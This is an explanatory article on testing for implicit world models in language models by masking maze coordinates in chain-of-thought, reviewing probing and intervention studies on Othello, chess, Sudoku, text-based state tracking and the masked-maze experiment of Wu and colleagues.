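# Masking coordinates in chain-of-thought as a test for implicit world models

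## What the test asks and the terms it needs

Masking coordinates in chain-of-thought tests whether a language model keeps track of a situation that it does not describe in words. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and on a maze that reasoning usually gives the current position at every step. For the test, researchers replace each position with a blank placeholder and train a model on the altered text. They then check whether the model still solves mazes and whether a small classifier can recover the missing positions from the numbers inside the model. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this on small mazes in *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*. The model still solved the mazes and the classifier recovered the positions, which they interpreted as a sign of an "implicit" world model. Whether that interpretation is right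 depends on how the term is defined.

One line from their training text, with the position as a pair of numbers, goes like this:

> I will follow this path until I reach (246, 246)

With the coordinates masked, it becomes:

> I will follow this path until I reach ▢

The two numbers give a position in the maze image, first across and then down. The maze has five columns and five rows, and the example contains only five different values (83, 165, 246, 328 and 410), so (246, 246) is evidently the middle cell. The traveller has just come down to it from the top row.

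To continue correctly after the blank, the model needs its position or equivalent information. In this maze the correct continuation is to turn left, which is right from the middle cell but may not be from the cell above it. The words before the blank don't identify the cell. They give a direction but no distance, because the path continues until it meets a wall, and the walls are in the picture. With the coordinates in place, the model can look up its position a few words back. Without them, it has to get that information from somewhere else. It also has to produce coordinates eventually, because the task requires the finished path as a list of waypoints (seven in this maze).

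### What happens at a placeholder

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or special symbols such as the placeholder. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It writes by picking one, adding it to the sequence and repeating the process. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that training a model to predict the next token reveals little about the method it learns. It might predict well by using which words tend to follow which, or by building something closer to a map.

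The sequence passes through a stack of layers between the input and the prediction. At each layer, the model holds a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. The number of layers and the length of the list vary widely between models. A model of Manhattan taxi rides, discussed again below, has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers in each hidden state. Together, all these numbers are called activations.

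Each layer changes the hidden states partly through attention, which brings information from other tokens into the current one. In models that write text, attention is causal, meaning that a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The placeholder is always the same token, so it enters the first layer as the same list of numbers whichever cell the traveller is in. If its hidden states in higher layers differ from cell to cell, attention must have brought in the difference from the picture, the question and the text so far, or from the placeholder's position in the text.

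The reasoning text that a model writes before its answer goes by the name of chain-of-thought, or, for a single piece of it, a trace. Wu and colleagues describe a trace as a series of pairs, $(r_1, o_1), (r_2, o_2), \dots, (r_H, o_H)$. Each $r$ is a step of reasoning, such as a decision to go down. Each $o$ is an observation of the situation, and it can take three forms:

- text, such as coordinates, which they call verbal world modeling
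- a generated picture of the maze so far, which they call visual world modeling
- nothing at all, which they call implicit world modeling

Masking produces the empty form, so "implicit world modeling" is first of all the name of a format for traces, and a model can write in that format whatever is or isn't going on inside it. Wu and colleagues also concede that implicit and verbal world modeling are hard to separate strictly, since the reasoning steps often contain partial descriptions of the situation. In their own example, the trace includes a remark that the boundary of the maze lies directly above, which places the traveller in the top row. The remark comes after the blank for that cell, so it cannot help fill that blank, but the model can use it at every later one.

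A model has to learn to write placeholders through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example traces together with their answers. The maze experiment used BAGEL, a unified multimodal model, which means it both reads and generates text and images. Wu and colleagues could therefore train the same starting model on traces with coordinates, with pictures, and with neither.

The last term, the probe, is a small classifier. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, describe it as a simple function that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some human-interpretable aspect of the world. The function is typically linear, and sometimes a small network with one or two layers. To predict the column of a maze cell, a linear probe takes the hidden state $z$ at a placeholder, computes a score $s_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k$ for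 each of the five columns, and picks the column with the highest score. A second set of scores gives the row. Training adjusts only the weights $w$ and $b$, and the model under study stays frozen. If the path visits the columns equally often, guessing is right one time in five, so a probe that does far better on traces it was not trained on has found the position in the hidden state, which means the position is decodable. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, a November 2026 paper on stories rather than mazes, still treats such probes as the standard tool but warns that their scores need careful interpretation.

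### Two meanings of "world model"

People who argue about world models often mean different things by the term. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), a study of small models trained on variants of the board game Othello, distinguishes two meanings. In interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, a world model is an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that produced the data. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, a world model is an explicit model of dynamics that predicts what an action will lead to.

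The reinforcement-learning usage owes much of its popularity to Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), who trained a large network to model an environment and then a small controller to act with its help. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives a standard form of such a model, $p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$, which is the probability of the next observation given the history so far and the action taken. Zhu distinguishes this from a policy, which maps the history to an action. A policy can be good without any explicit model of dynamics. A program that solves mazes is a policy, and its success alone doesn't show whether it also contains such a model. Li and colleagues make the same point with tic-tac-toe: a lookup table of move sequences could predict every board perfectly, but it would be unhelpful to say that the table has a model of the game.

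In the maze, "the traveller is in column three, row three" describes state, and "going down from column three, row one, leads to row three, because a wall stops the path there" describes dynamics. A model might handle the dynamics well without keeping any state beyond what is in the text, if it reads each position there and writes down the next one. Masking prevents this by hiding the written positions. The input picture shows the start but never the current position, so to have the correct position internally at the fifth blank, the model must compute it from the start, the walls and the moves. A test for state therefore also involves dynamics. An implicit world model, in the full sense that masking is meant to test, is an internal state that follows the true state of the task and that the model updates and uses without writing it out.

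### Three claims of rising strength

That definition bundles together three claims, and evidence for one of them is easy to take for evidence of the next.

The weakest claim is that the state is decodable. Li and colleagues define this by splitting the network into $f_1$, which turns the input $x$ into the hidden state $z$, and $f_2$, which turns $z$ into the output. The position is decodable if some simple function $g$, the probe, satisfies $g(f_1(x)) =$ the true cell, at least to a good approximation. They call the representation learned only if no equally simple function can read the position directly from $x$. If one can, the input already contained the position in plain form, so decoding it from $z$ doesn't show that the network learned it.

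A stronger claim is that the model uses the state, meaning that the next move $f_2$ produces depends on $z$ through $g(z)$, the decoded cell. A good probe score doesn't guarantee this because, as Li and colleagues point out, the position can be in one part of a hidden state while the rest of the network uses only the other part.

A maze model's position could easily be decodable even though the model does not use it. Suppose the model solves the whole maze while processing the picture and stores the solution as a list of moves: right, down, left, down, left, down. At each blank it takes the next move from the list. The position might still be present in its activations as a by-product of finding the route, and a probe would recover it, but erasing the position would not change the model's moves.

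Distinguishing these cases requires an intervention, meaning a deliberate change to the hidden state. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) intervened on the taxi model, which Vafa and colleagues had earlier trained on random walks through Manhattan's street map, with some 4,500 intersections. They subtracted the pattern of activations that represents the current intersection and added the pattern for another one, chosen so that a different move would now reach the destination. They found that the model uses its position to choose moves. It picked the move that was right for the new location in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when they added patterns for random intersections and 0% without the edit.

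The third and strongest claim is that the model updates the state by rules that hold in new situations. A maze model might instead learn its updates piecemeal from five-by-five grids, with one association for each cell and each corridor shape in training. It keeps a position and uses it to choose moves, so an intervention would succeed. But its update rules don't carry over to a six-by-six grid or a detour longer than any in its training data, so its tracked position drifts from the true one and its moves go wrong. Li and colleagues call a representation that works only in some subset of situations a local world model, and they suspect it is the most one can hope to find in general-purpose systems. Their criteria deliberately leave out the effects of actions, so this third claim requires more than their criteria do.

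The taxi model shows how hard it can be to judge the third claim. Beckmann and colleagues could decode 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. Yet when the destinations were much farther away than in training (typically 32 moves instead of 9), the model made an illegal move on 8.5% of rides. When the researchers kept forcing it off its route, the figure was 25.6%. Vafa and colleagues had taken failures like these as evidence of an incoherent map. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the map is faithful but the model loses track of its position, because the signal for the current intersection weakens and the patterns for other intersections interfere. When they reinforced the correct position after every move, the share of long-distance rides with an illegal move fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. So the model had largely learned which streets connect to which, but its failures still count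 against the claim that an unwritten position stays correct in unfamiliar conditions.

### The steps of the test

Wu and colleagues carried out the masking, the accuracy comparison and the probing. The work on board games supplies the method for the interventions. The full test runs in this order:

1. Choose a task in which a program can compute the true state at every step.
2. Write example traces that state the position, and make a copy of them with a placeholder in place of every coordinate.
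3. Measure how well the remaining text, the image and the step number predict the masked values by themselves.
4. Fine-tune one copy of the model on the full traces and another on the masked ones, and compare how often each solves new examples.
5. Record the masked model's hidden state at every placeholder and every layer.
6. Train a probe for each layer on some of the traces, score it on others, and compare the result with the same probe on a model with random weights.
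7. Edit the hidden states so that the probe reads a different position, and see whether the model's next move changes to match.
8. Repeat the probing and the editing on situations unlike any in the training data.

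## How probes found board states in models trained on game moves

The masked-coordinate test takes its method from experiments on board games, in which a model reads and predicts lists of moves. The lists don't include the board state, so nobody has to mask it. A short program can compute the true board after every move, which makes it easy to check whether a probe recovers the right board from the model's hidden states.

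Researchers studied chess first. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), they trained transformers (the layered attention-based networks behind most language models) on chess games. They tested the models without probes, by writing prompts in chess notation and checking the continuations against the real board. Good continuations suggest that a model follows the game, but they don't show how it represents the board internally.

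### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked for board states inside a model trained on game moves. They chose Othello, which has simpler rules than chess but far too many possible games to memorise. Two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour.

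A transcript lists only the square of each new disc, such as E3, and leaves out the colours and flips. It is easy to work out whether a square is occupied, because discs never leave the board and the square only has to appear somewhere in the list. A disc's colour is harder to work out, because the disc can flip several times and its current colour may depend on much of the game so far.

The model, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and 512 numbers in each hidden state. It started from random weights, with no information about the rules or which squares are neighbours, and trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Training reduced the share of its top predictions that were illegal moves from 93% to 0.01%. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opens with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was still only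 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to classify it as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The error of linear probes never fell below 20%, and the same probes on an untrained network were wrong about 27% of the time. Even random weights preserve some information about the moves, so the untrained network is a better baseline than guessing, and the linear probes improved on it only a little. The error of two-layer probes fell to 1.7% at the model's seventh layer, while on the untrained network it stayed above 25%. They concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

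To find out whether the model uses this board, they edited it. They took a position $B$ and a target board $B'$ that differed from it in one square, and adjusted the hidden state $x$ at the latest move until the probe $p_\theta$ read $B'$:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's reading is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each adjustment. Editing one layer wasn't enough, because the next layer brings in unedited information from earlier moves and partly restores the old board. So the researchers edited the fourth layer and every layer after it.

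If $B'$ allows $N$ legal moves, the model's top $N$ predictions should now be exactly those moves. Over 1,000 cases, the edited model averaged 0.12 errors per case, counting both illegal moves among the $N$ and legal moves left out, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, the target was a board that no legal game can reach, and the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. This is the paper's most persuasive evidence, because a model that had only memorised move sequences would have none that led to such a board.

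In a side result, probes of moderate size decoded a square's state most accurately when it had been unchanged for some time, and less accurately just after a change. A maze traveller's position changes at every step, so a probe for it always has to decode a position that has just changed, which is the harder case.

### Mine and yours instead of black and white

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained model and changed only the labels. Their probes classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, up from 75% with black, white and empty.

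Simple algebra explains the gap. Let $m$ be $+1$ if a disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $p$ be $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. The disc's colour is then $c = m \cdot p$, with $+1$ for black. If the hidden state contains $m$ and $p$ separately, a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of them, which cannot match the sign of their product in all four cases. A two-layer probe can compute the product. A linear probe that found every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc would be right about 76% of the time (53% plus half of 47%), close to the accuracy of the black-and-white probes.

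So the nonlinearity came from the researchers' labels. The model uses a simpler coding, in which discs are "mine" or "yours". This suits the task because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. A poor probe score may therefore mean only that the probe has the wrong target. The reanalysis also shows that a two-layer probe can perform a computation step that the model has not done, which is one reason probes need controls.

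Nanda and colleagues also simplified editing by replacing the earlier method's many small adjustments with a single vector added at each layer, pointing in the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for one square. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors per case, about the same as before, and erasing a disc left 0.02.

They also found that the board doesn't account for everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appear at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this happens more often towards the end. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a cruder method may be enough. But edits to the board worked in end games too, with 0.112 errors per case, so the model seems to use the board alongside some shortcut. Other researchers go further and describe Othello-GPT as a large collection of local rules, though this is disputed.

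The basic finding extends to other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without labelled examples.

### Chess and the skill of the players

Random games are unusual training data, and the Othello methods had worked poorly on a model trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected the human dataset had been too small, and trained models on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess. The models processed each game one character at a time. The larger model, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the chess program Stockfish at its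 weakest setting.

A chess square can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either colour, which gives 13 possible states. Linear probes classified squares with 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% on an untrained network. That baseline makes 99.6% a little less impressive, but the gap is still large.

For the intervention, Karvonen picked a piece that the model was about to move, such as the pawn on C2, and subtracted the vector for "my pawn on C2" from the hidden states, leaving the transcript unchanged. If the model uses its internal board, its next moves should be legal on a board without that pawn. They were legal 92% of the time after the edit and 41% without it, since the unedited model often moved that pawn. However, the edit also made the positions of other pawns less distinct.

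Probes can also decode player skill from models trained on human games, because strong and weak players make different moves. One probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. Karvonen then computed a "skill vector" by subtracting the average activations in games between weak players from those in games between strong players. Adding this vector raised the larger model's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves, but by less than three percentage points in ordinary games. One possible explanation is that random opening moves resemble weak play, so the model predicts weak moves to follow. Subtracting the vector in ordinary games cut the win rate from 69.6% to 11.9%.

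A model can encode any information that helps it predict the next token, whether or not that information describes the board. For example, a maze model might encode the number of steps left. If that number correlates with position in the training mazes, a probe for position could partly rely on it.

The evidence is weaker for games with hidden information. *Emergent World Beliefs* (Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on more than two million simulated poker hands. Nonlinear probes identified the rank of a hand, such as a pair, with about 98% accuracy, and linear probes with about 80%. Probe estimates of the chance of winning, which depends on cards the player can't see, had a correlation of 0.59 with the simulated values. Both kinds of information were strongest in the earliest layers, where hidden states are still close to the input, so the probes may have computed part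 of the information themselves. The study included no interventions, so it doesn't show whether the model uses either kind of information.

### Several sets of rules in one model

In Othello, a sequence of moves leads to exactly one board. Chawla and colleagues trained single models on two games at once, so the moves no longer always determined the board. One Othello variant, NoMidFlip, flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped row. Another, DelFlank, deletes trapped discs and lets players move next to any disc of their own. Moves have the same names in every game, so the same opening can be legal under two sets of rules and produce a different board under each.

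The models shared a board representation across games. Vectors from a probe trained on one game could edit the board in the other nearly as well as vectors from that game's own probe. The model also learned the same structure for Othello and a third variant, Iago, which keeps Othello's rules but scrambles the names of the squares. The probe directions for these two versions initially looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical directions. After a rotation that aligned the two sets as closely as possible, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 when the same procedure was applied to random directions.

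How the model handles an ambiguous opening depends on how common that opening is in training. The same moves are often legal in both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip for much of the opening, and the model then keeps information about both boards. A small group of components around the fourth and fifth layers determines which rules the predictions follow. Of the probability on moves legal in only one of the two games, the share on ordinary Othello moves fell from 48% to 1% when these components were pushed towards NoMidFlip.

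Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 should still be legal in ordinary Othello at move 10, so ambiguous sequences are rare. On these sequences, a probe for the DelFlank board was right on only 67% of squares at the fifth layer, although it did well on normal DelFlank games. A probe for the ordinary board was right on 99%. The model mainly represented the ordinary board, and its representation of the DelFlank board had degraded. A high probe score therefore applies to the kind of input tested, and the same state can be nearly absent on sequences that were very rare in training. The models were small and trained on equal mixtures of two games, so how larger models handle many sets of rules is still unknown.

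### Sudoku and the choice of what to decode

The square can be the wrong unit for a probe, even though it is the natural one. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer model to write out Sudoku solutions step by step, and it solved 97.5% of new puzzles. A Sudoku has 81 cells, and each digit from 1 to 9 must appear once in every row, column and three-by-three box.

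Probes for the digit in each cell reached only 80% accuracy. Probes for a different question, whether a given digit is already present in a given row, column or box, were perfect in the middle layers. There are 243 such facts, nine digits for each of 27 groups. Probes for the digits still possible in a cell were perfect as well, and the rules explain why. Let $a_{S,d}$ be 1 if digit $d$ is already in group $S$, and 0 otherwise. Digit $d$ is possible in an empty cell exactly when

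$$a_{\text{row},d} + a_{\text{column},d} + a_{\text{box},d} = 0$$

A linear probe can test this sum, but it can't use the same three numbers to find the digit in a filled cell, because a digit can appear in the row, column and box without being in the cell where they meet.

The model uses these features. Kniazev and Fijalkow took the digit the model was about to place and edited the hidden state as if that digit were already in the cell's row, column and box. The top prediction changed in 99% of cases. When they made the edit at the fourth layer, the new prediction was a legal placement 73% of the time, so the edit mostly redirected the model's prediction rather than just disrupting it.

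Unlike an Othello transcript, a Sudoku transcript gives both a cell and its digit in each token, so it directly records the contents of every filled cell. The model can look up these digits through attention and has little need to copy them all into a single hidden state. The 80% score therefore doesn't mean that the model lacks access to the other digits.

When the researchers applied a probe trained on the start of the puzzle to later steps, its exact accuracy fell towards zero, although it still ranked present digits above absent ones almost perfectly in the middle layers. The cut-off between "present" and "absent" had been set on nearly empty grids and did not fit full ones. A probe trained on early blanks in a maze trace could fail on later blanks for the same reason.

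### Models that read text

Masked traces are written in ordinary language, so evidence from text models is more relevant to them than evidence from models trained on game moves. Before Othello-GPT, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) found signs of tracked state in BART and T5, two pretrained models in which one part reads the text and another writes the continuation. (This is Belinda Li, not the Li of the Othello work.)

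One task, Alchemy, describes several beakers of coloured liquid, then gives instructions to pour, mix or drain them. Another, TextWorld, is a text adventure with doors, chests and keys. The researchers fine-tuned the models to continue such texts and trained linear probes to read the final state of each object. In Alchemy, the probe on T5 was right for 75.5% of beakers, compared with 62.7% for a baseline that assumed nothing had changed. The probe was right about every beaker in only 14.3% of cases, and the baseline in none. In TextWorld, the probe was right for 96.9% of objects and 53.8% of complete states.

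These scores are far below those for board games, and the Alchemy margin for single beakers is modest, but the intervention makes the result more convincing. The researchers wrote one text that empties the first beaker and another that empties the second. In the first text's hidden states, they replaced those at the description of the second beaker with the corresponding states from the second text. The combined states, which no actual text had produced, should represent both beakers as empty. T5's next instruction was consistent with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, up from 37.9% and 29.1% with the unmixed states. For BART, the figure rose to 57.7%, from 20.4% and 16.1%.

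*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) reports a less favourable result from testing such models' predictions instead of using probes. The tests suggested that the models either don't capture the state of the world or don't use it. Both findings can be true, since an imperfect state may influence predictions without making them reliable.

### Following many moves with few layers

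An Othello game can have 60 moves, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. If the model updated its board one move at a time, using one layer per update, it would run out of layers early in the game.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied state tracking with a simple task in which models read a sequence of instructions for rearranging three or five objects and had to give the resulting order after each one. Many other tracking problems reduce to the five-object version. The main experiments used a pretrained model with 160 million parameters, fine-tuned on sequences of 100 rearrangements.

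The researchers found no sign of step-by-step simulation. Instead, the models combined neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combined the pairs, and so on. This works because the grouping of rearrangements doesn't affect the result:

$$a_0 a_1 a_2 a_3 = (a_0 a_1)(a_2 a_3)$$

Each layer doubles the number of instructions covered, so seven layers are enough in principle for 100. Probe and intervention results both fitted this pattern. The share of states readable by a probe grew roughly exponentially with depth, and the part of the sequence that still mattered at each layer shrank towards the last token. Some models also used a shortcut in which they first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then found the rest by combining groups. These models generally did worse on long sequences. All the models were accurate up to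 roughly the training length and then failed abruptly.

A model that works this way has the correct state at every step, but it doesn't compute the state at step five by updating the state at step four. If a researcher edits the position at the fourth blank in a masked trace and the position at the fifth stays the same, the model may have recomputed it from the start of the route, so the failed edit would not prove that the model tracks nothing. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the same method for situations described in ordinary prose.

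### From game transcripts to masked traces

Wu and colleagues cite the Othello work as the source of their approach, and their probes were nonlinear, like the successful ones in the first Othello study. They call their analysis "intriguing but preliminary". Much of the method transfers directly to mazes, and the kind of edits that worked in Othello and chess could also be tried there.

Othello-GPT, however, started from random weights and never had to describe a board. The maze model had already been pretrained extensively on text and images, and training on the final list of waypoints rewards it for having the coordinates available. The maze result is therefore weaker evidence than the Othello-GPT result that a model develops such a state without being trained on descriptions of it.

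The inputs differ even more, because an Othello transcript contains no verbal description of the board, while a masked trace still contains prose about walls, turns and dead ends and comes with a picture of the maze. The Othello equivalent would be a transcript with a photograph of the opening position and a running commentary, with only the names of the squares deleted. A probe could then recover part of the board from the commentary. In the original experiment, the gap between the trained and untrained networks is good evidence that the model learned to compute the board from the moves. With a masked trace, some of that gap could arise because a trained model reads the remaining prose better than an untrained one.

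## The experiment that masked maze coordinates

The maze experiment is a small part of a paper by Wu and colleagues, who work at Tsinghua University and the technology company ByteDance, on when a model reasons better if it can draw what it is reasoning about. Their "visual superiority hypothesis" is that pictures help on tasks grounded in the physical world, because they carry more information than words and because models have learned a lot about that world from images and video. In their tests, pictures helped on five of seven tasks, and mazes were one of the two exceptions. The probe was a follow-up meant to explain why a model could do so well on mazes without writing down its position.

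### Three formats for one maze

Each step of reasoning comes with a picture in the visual format, coordinates in the verbal format and nothing in the implicit format. The researchers produced the maze traces from templates and then reworded them to sound more natural. Visual maze traces contain pictures with a blue line marking the route so far, but they also give the coordinates in the text. Deleting the pictures produces the verbal format, and masking the coordinates as well produces the implicit format. Because the study has no traces that combine pictures with masked coordinates, comparing the visual and verbal formats on mazes measures what pictures add to coordinates but gives little evidence of how well pictures could replace them.

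In the original text, each pair of coordinates sits between two tags that mark it as a point in the image. Masking replaces the two numbers with a placeholder and leaves the tags and the rest of the sentence unchanged. In the talk *World Models and Human-like Reasoning*, Wu (2026), the paper's first author, gives a masked passage that still mentions the walls and the direction of the next move.

The masking applies to every coordinate in the reasoning, including those that don't describe the traveller's current position. The paper's example trace opens with the start and goal coordinates. Later it gives the cell where the next move will end, then repeats it as the new position. The printed version skips some steps in the middle, but it has eleven coordinates before the final list of waypoints. Six refer to the start or goal cell, which the picture marks with a red dot and a blue cross. Only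 the other five require the model to work out where a move ends. A probe score averaged over all the placeholders combines both kinds, so it could be fairly high even if the model were poor at following the route.

Sokoban, the other exception, received the same treatment. In this puzzle, a player in a room has to push a box onto a target square. The rooms were six to ten cells wide and had one box each, so a model has to track two positions, the player's and the box's. A search algorithm found the best solution, and the researchers added random detours in which the player walks into a wall and has to turn back. The language model Seed 1.6 then wrote the reasoning by explaining what changed from one picture to the next.

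On other tasks, "implicit" refers to a different edit. For example, one task shows a folded sheet of paper with holes punched in it and asks about the holes after unfolding. Wu and colleagues left descriptions of the paper's state out of the implicit traces for this task, so there are no placeholders at which to probe the model. Partial descriptions of the state can remain in the reasoning on any task, so they count a trace as verbal only if it expresses the state explicitly, such as with coordinates or a grid of symbols. By that standard, "I am in the top row, with a wall to my left" is still implicit.

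### Fine-tuning and accuracy

The researchers fine-tuned BAGEL, an open-source model built on the language model Qwen2.5, separately on each format. They used 8,448 training mazes and 480 test mazes, all five by five. They set fine-tuning to 4,000 steps, each with eight sequences of up to about 32,000 tokens. That is roughly a billion tokens, or about 120,000 for each training maze. A single trace is far shorter, so the model probably went through every maze many times.

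The table below gives scores for the visual format, the only one for which Wu and colleagues list exact figures for all seven tasks on their project page.

| Task | Written state in the verbal format | Format with the best result | Score of the visual format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper folding | Two grids of symbols | Visual | 39.2% |
| Views of a stack of cubes | Grid of characters | Visual | 76.8% |
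| Rearranging objects in a scene | Not tried | Visual | 66.6% |
| Tracking a bouncing ball | Not tried | Visual | 57.6% |
| Directions in photographed rooms | Not tried | Visual | 38.4% |
| Maze | Coordinates | Implicit, by a slight margin | 70.6% |
| Sokoban | Coordinates | No notable gain from pictures | 39.3% |

The model with pictures solved 339 of the 480 mazes (70.6%). Wu and colleagues describe the implicit format's advantage over it as "slight". One percentage point is about five mazes, so the difference may be only a few mazes.

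The cube task suggests why pictures help elsewhere. The model sees a stack of coloured cubes from three sides and has to count the cubes of one colour from a fourth. Wu and colleagues checked the model's intermediate views, ignoring colour. More than half of the generated pictures were right, but the views written as grids of characters almost never were, which made them of little use for later steps. In paper folding, the visual format did as well as the verbal format with less than a quarter of the training examples.

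The gain was less consistent for the photographed rooms. Pictures raised the score from 46.5% to 60.9% on questions about where an object is relative to the camera, and from 37.3% to 54.4% on questions about where a part of the room is. On the other four kinds of question, the visual format did slightly worse than the implicit one. Overall, the visual format scored 38.4% and the implicit one 34.8%.

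A maze has a much simpler state. Wu and colleagues argue that one or two pairs of coordinates are easy to track in words, so pictures add little. In the talk, Wu also says that such puzzles are commonly described with discrete coordinates, which suggests that a pretrained model is already familiar with them. According to their theoretical analysis, writing down the state adds no information when the starting state is fully visible and each move has only one possible result. To explain how the model manages without written coordinates, they propose that it carries the coordinates in its hidden states.

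The project page describes the implicit format as "sufficient" for mazes and Sokoban, which can only mean that it does about as well as the other formats. The visual format failed on about three in ten mazes and six in ten Sokoban puzzles, and larger models did better without fine-tuning on these tasks. Seed 1.8 solved 83.9% of the mazes, and Gemini 3 Flash solved 99.3% of the Sokoban puzzles. The maze experiment is therefore about a moderately good maze solver, and a full account of its internal state would also have to explain its errors.

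### The probe

To find out whether the coordinates were there, Wu and colleagues compared three versions of BAGEL with the same architecture:

- one with random weights
- the pretrained model, before any training on these mazes
- the model fine-tuned on masked maze traces

They recorded the hidden state at every placeholder, at every layer. They used 80% of these hidden states to train the probes and kept 20% for validation. Each probe was a network with two layers and 4,096 hidden units:

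$$\text{scores} = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 z + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $z$ is again the hidden state at the placeholder, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each number. One set of scores picks the column and another picks the row. The labels are the coordinates that the placeholder replaced.

The researchers measured accuracy separately for the column and the row and reported the average, $a = (a_x + a_y)/2$. Guessing gives an average of about 20% but gets both coordinates right for only 4% of cells. In general, the share of cells with both coordinates right is at most $a$ and at least $2a - 1$. An average of 95% therefore guarantees that at least 90% of cells are fully correct. An average of 60% guarantees only 20%, which is the share a probe would get if it always found the column and guessed the row.

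Probes on networks with random weights did no better than guessing. In board games, by contrast, probes on untrained networks did clearly better than chance, probably because a list of Othello or chess moves names the squares directly and even random layers preserve some of that information. A masked trace no longer names the cells, though a competent reader could still work out some positions from the remaining words. A random network may scramble those words too badly for the probe to use them, so the chance-level score doesn't measure how much information about positions remains in the text.

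The pretrained model did better than chance, although it had no training on these traces and solved none of the test mazes. Accuracy rose from the lower layers to the middle ones and then fell towards the last. Wu and colleagues suggest that the lower layers handle simple features and the last layers specialise in predicting the next token. The layout of the traces fits this explanation, because the token after a placeholder is always the closing tag, whatever cell the placeholder stands for, so predicting it doesn't require the position.

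The experiment's strongest result is that accuracy was nearly perfect after fine-tuning. The average was so high that the probe must have found both the row and the column at almost every placeholder. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model "already possesses the capability for implicit world modeling", and that it therefore doesn't necessarily benefit from writing down its position, let alone from drawing it. But they describe the analysis as preliminary. The probes show only that the position can be decoded, and their conclusion depends on the model also using it.

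### Coordinates in the final answer

Wu and colleagues also state that fine-tuning improved the probe's accuracy "despite providing no explicit coordinate supervision", meaning that the training did not specify which coordinates belonged at the placeholders. But the model still has to produce these coordinates in its final list of waypoints, which the masking leaves intact. The result would be more impressive if the model had developed the coordinates without ever having to produce them.

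Fine-tuning includes the answer. For a trace without pictures, the quantity that training reduces is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{H+1}\sum_{j}\log p_\theta(r_{i,j}\mid r_{i,<j},R_i)$$

Here $r_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th token of step $i$, and $R_i$ is everything before that step. The sum runs to $H+1$ because the final answer comes after the $H$ reasoning steps. When the model gives a low probability to a correct coordinate in the answer, training adjusts its weights to make that coordinate more likely.

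These adjustments also affect the placeholders. The correct token at a placeholder is always the same, so predicting it teaches the model nothing about position. But when the model later writes the answer, attention lets it use the hidden states of all earlier tokens, including the placeholders. Suppose it has to write (246, 246) as the third waypoint. If the hidden state at a placeholder contains that position, the model can retrieve it and give the right numbers a higher probability. Training then strengthens whatever computation put the position there.

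The answer supplies almost everything that the masking removed. In the paper's example, it lists seven cells in the order the traveller reaches them, and the reasoning goes through its cells in the same order. Only an explicit link between each waypoint and its placeholders is missing. If seven waypoints are typical, the training answers contain about 59,000 correct cells. The training therefore supervises coordinates indirectly, and the claim that it provides no coordinate supervision is accurate only for the placeholders themselves.

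This doesn't show that the supervision caused the improvement. The model could encode no coordinates at the placeholders and work out the whole list at the end from the picture and the directions in the text. Training on the answers could explain the rise from the pretrained model's above-chance score to nearly 100%, but not the above-chance score itself, since the pretrained model hadn't been trained on them.

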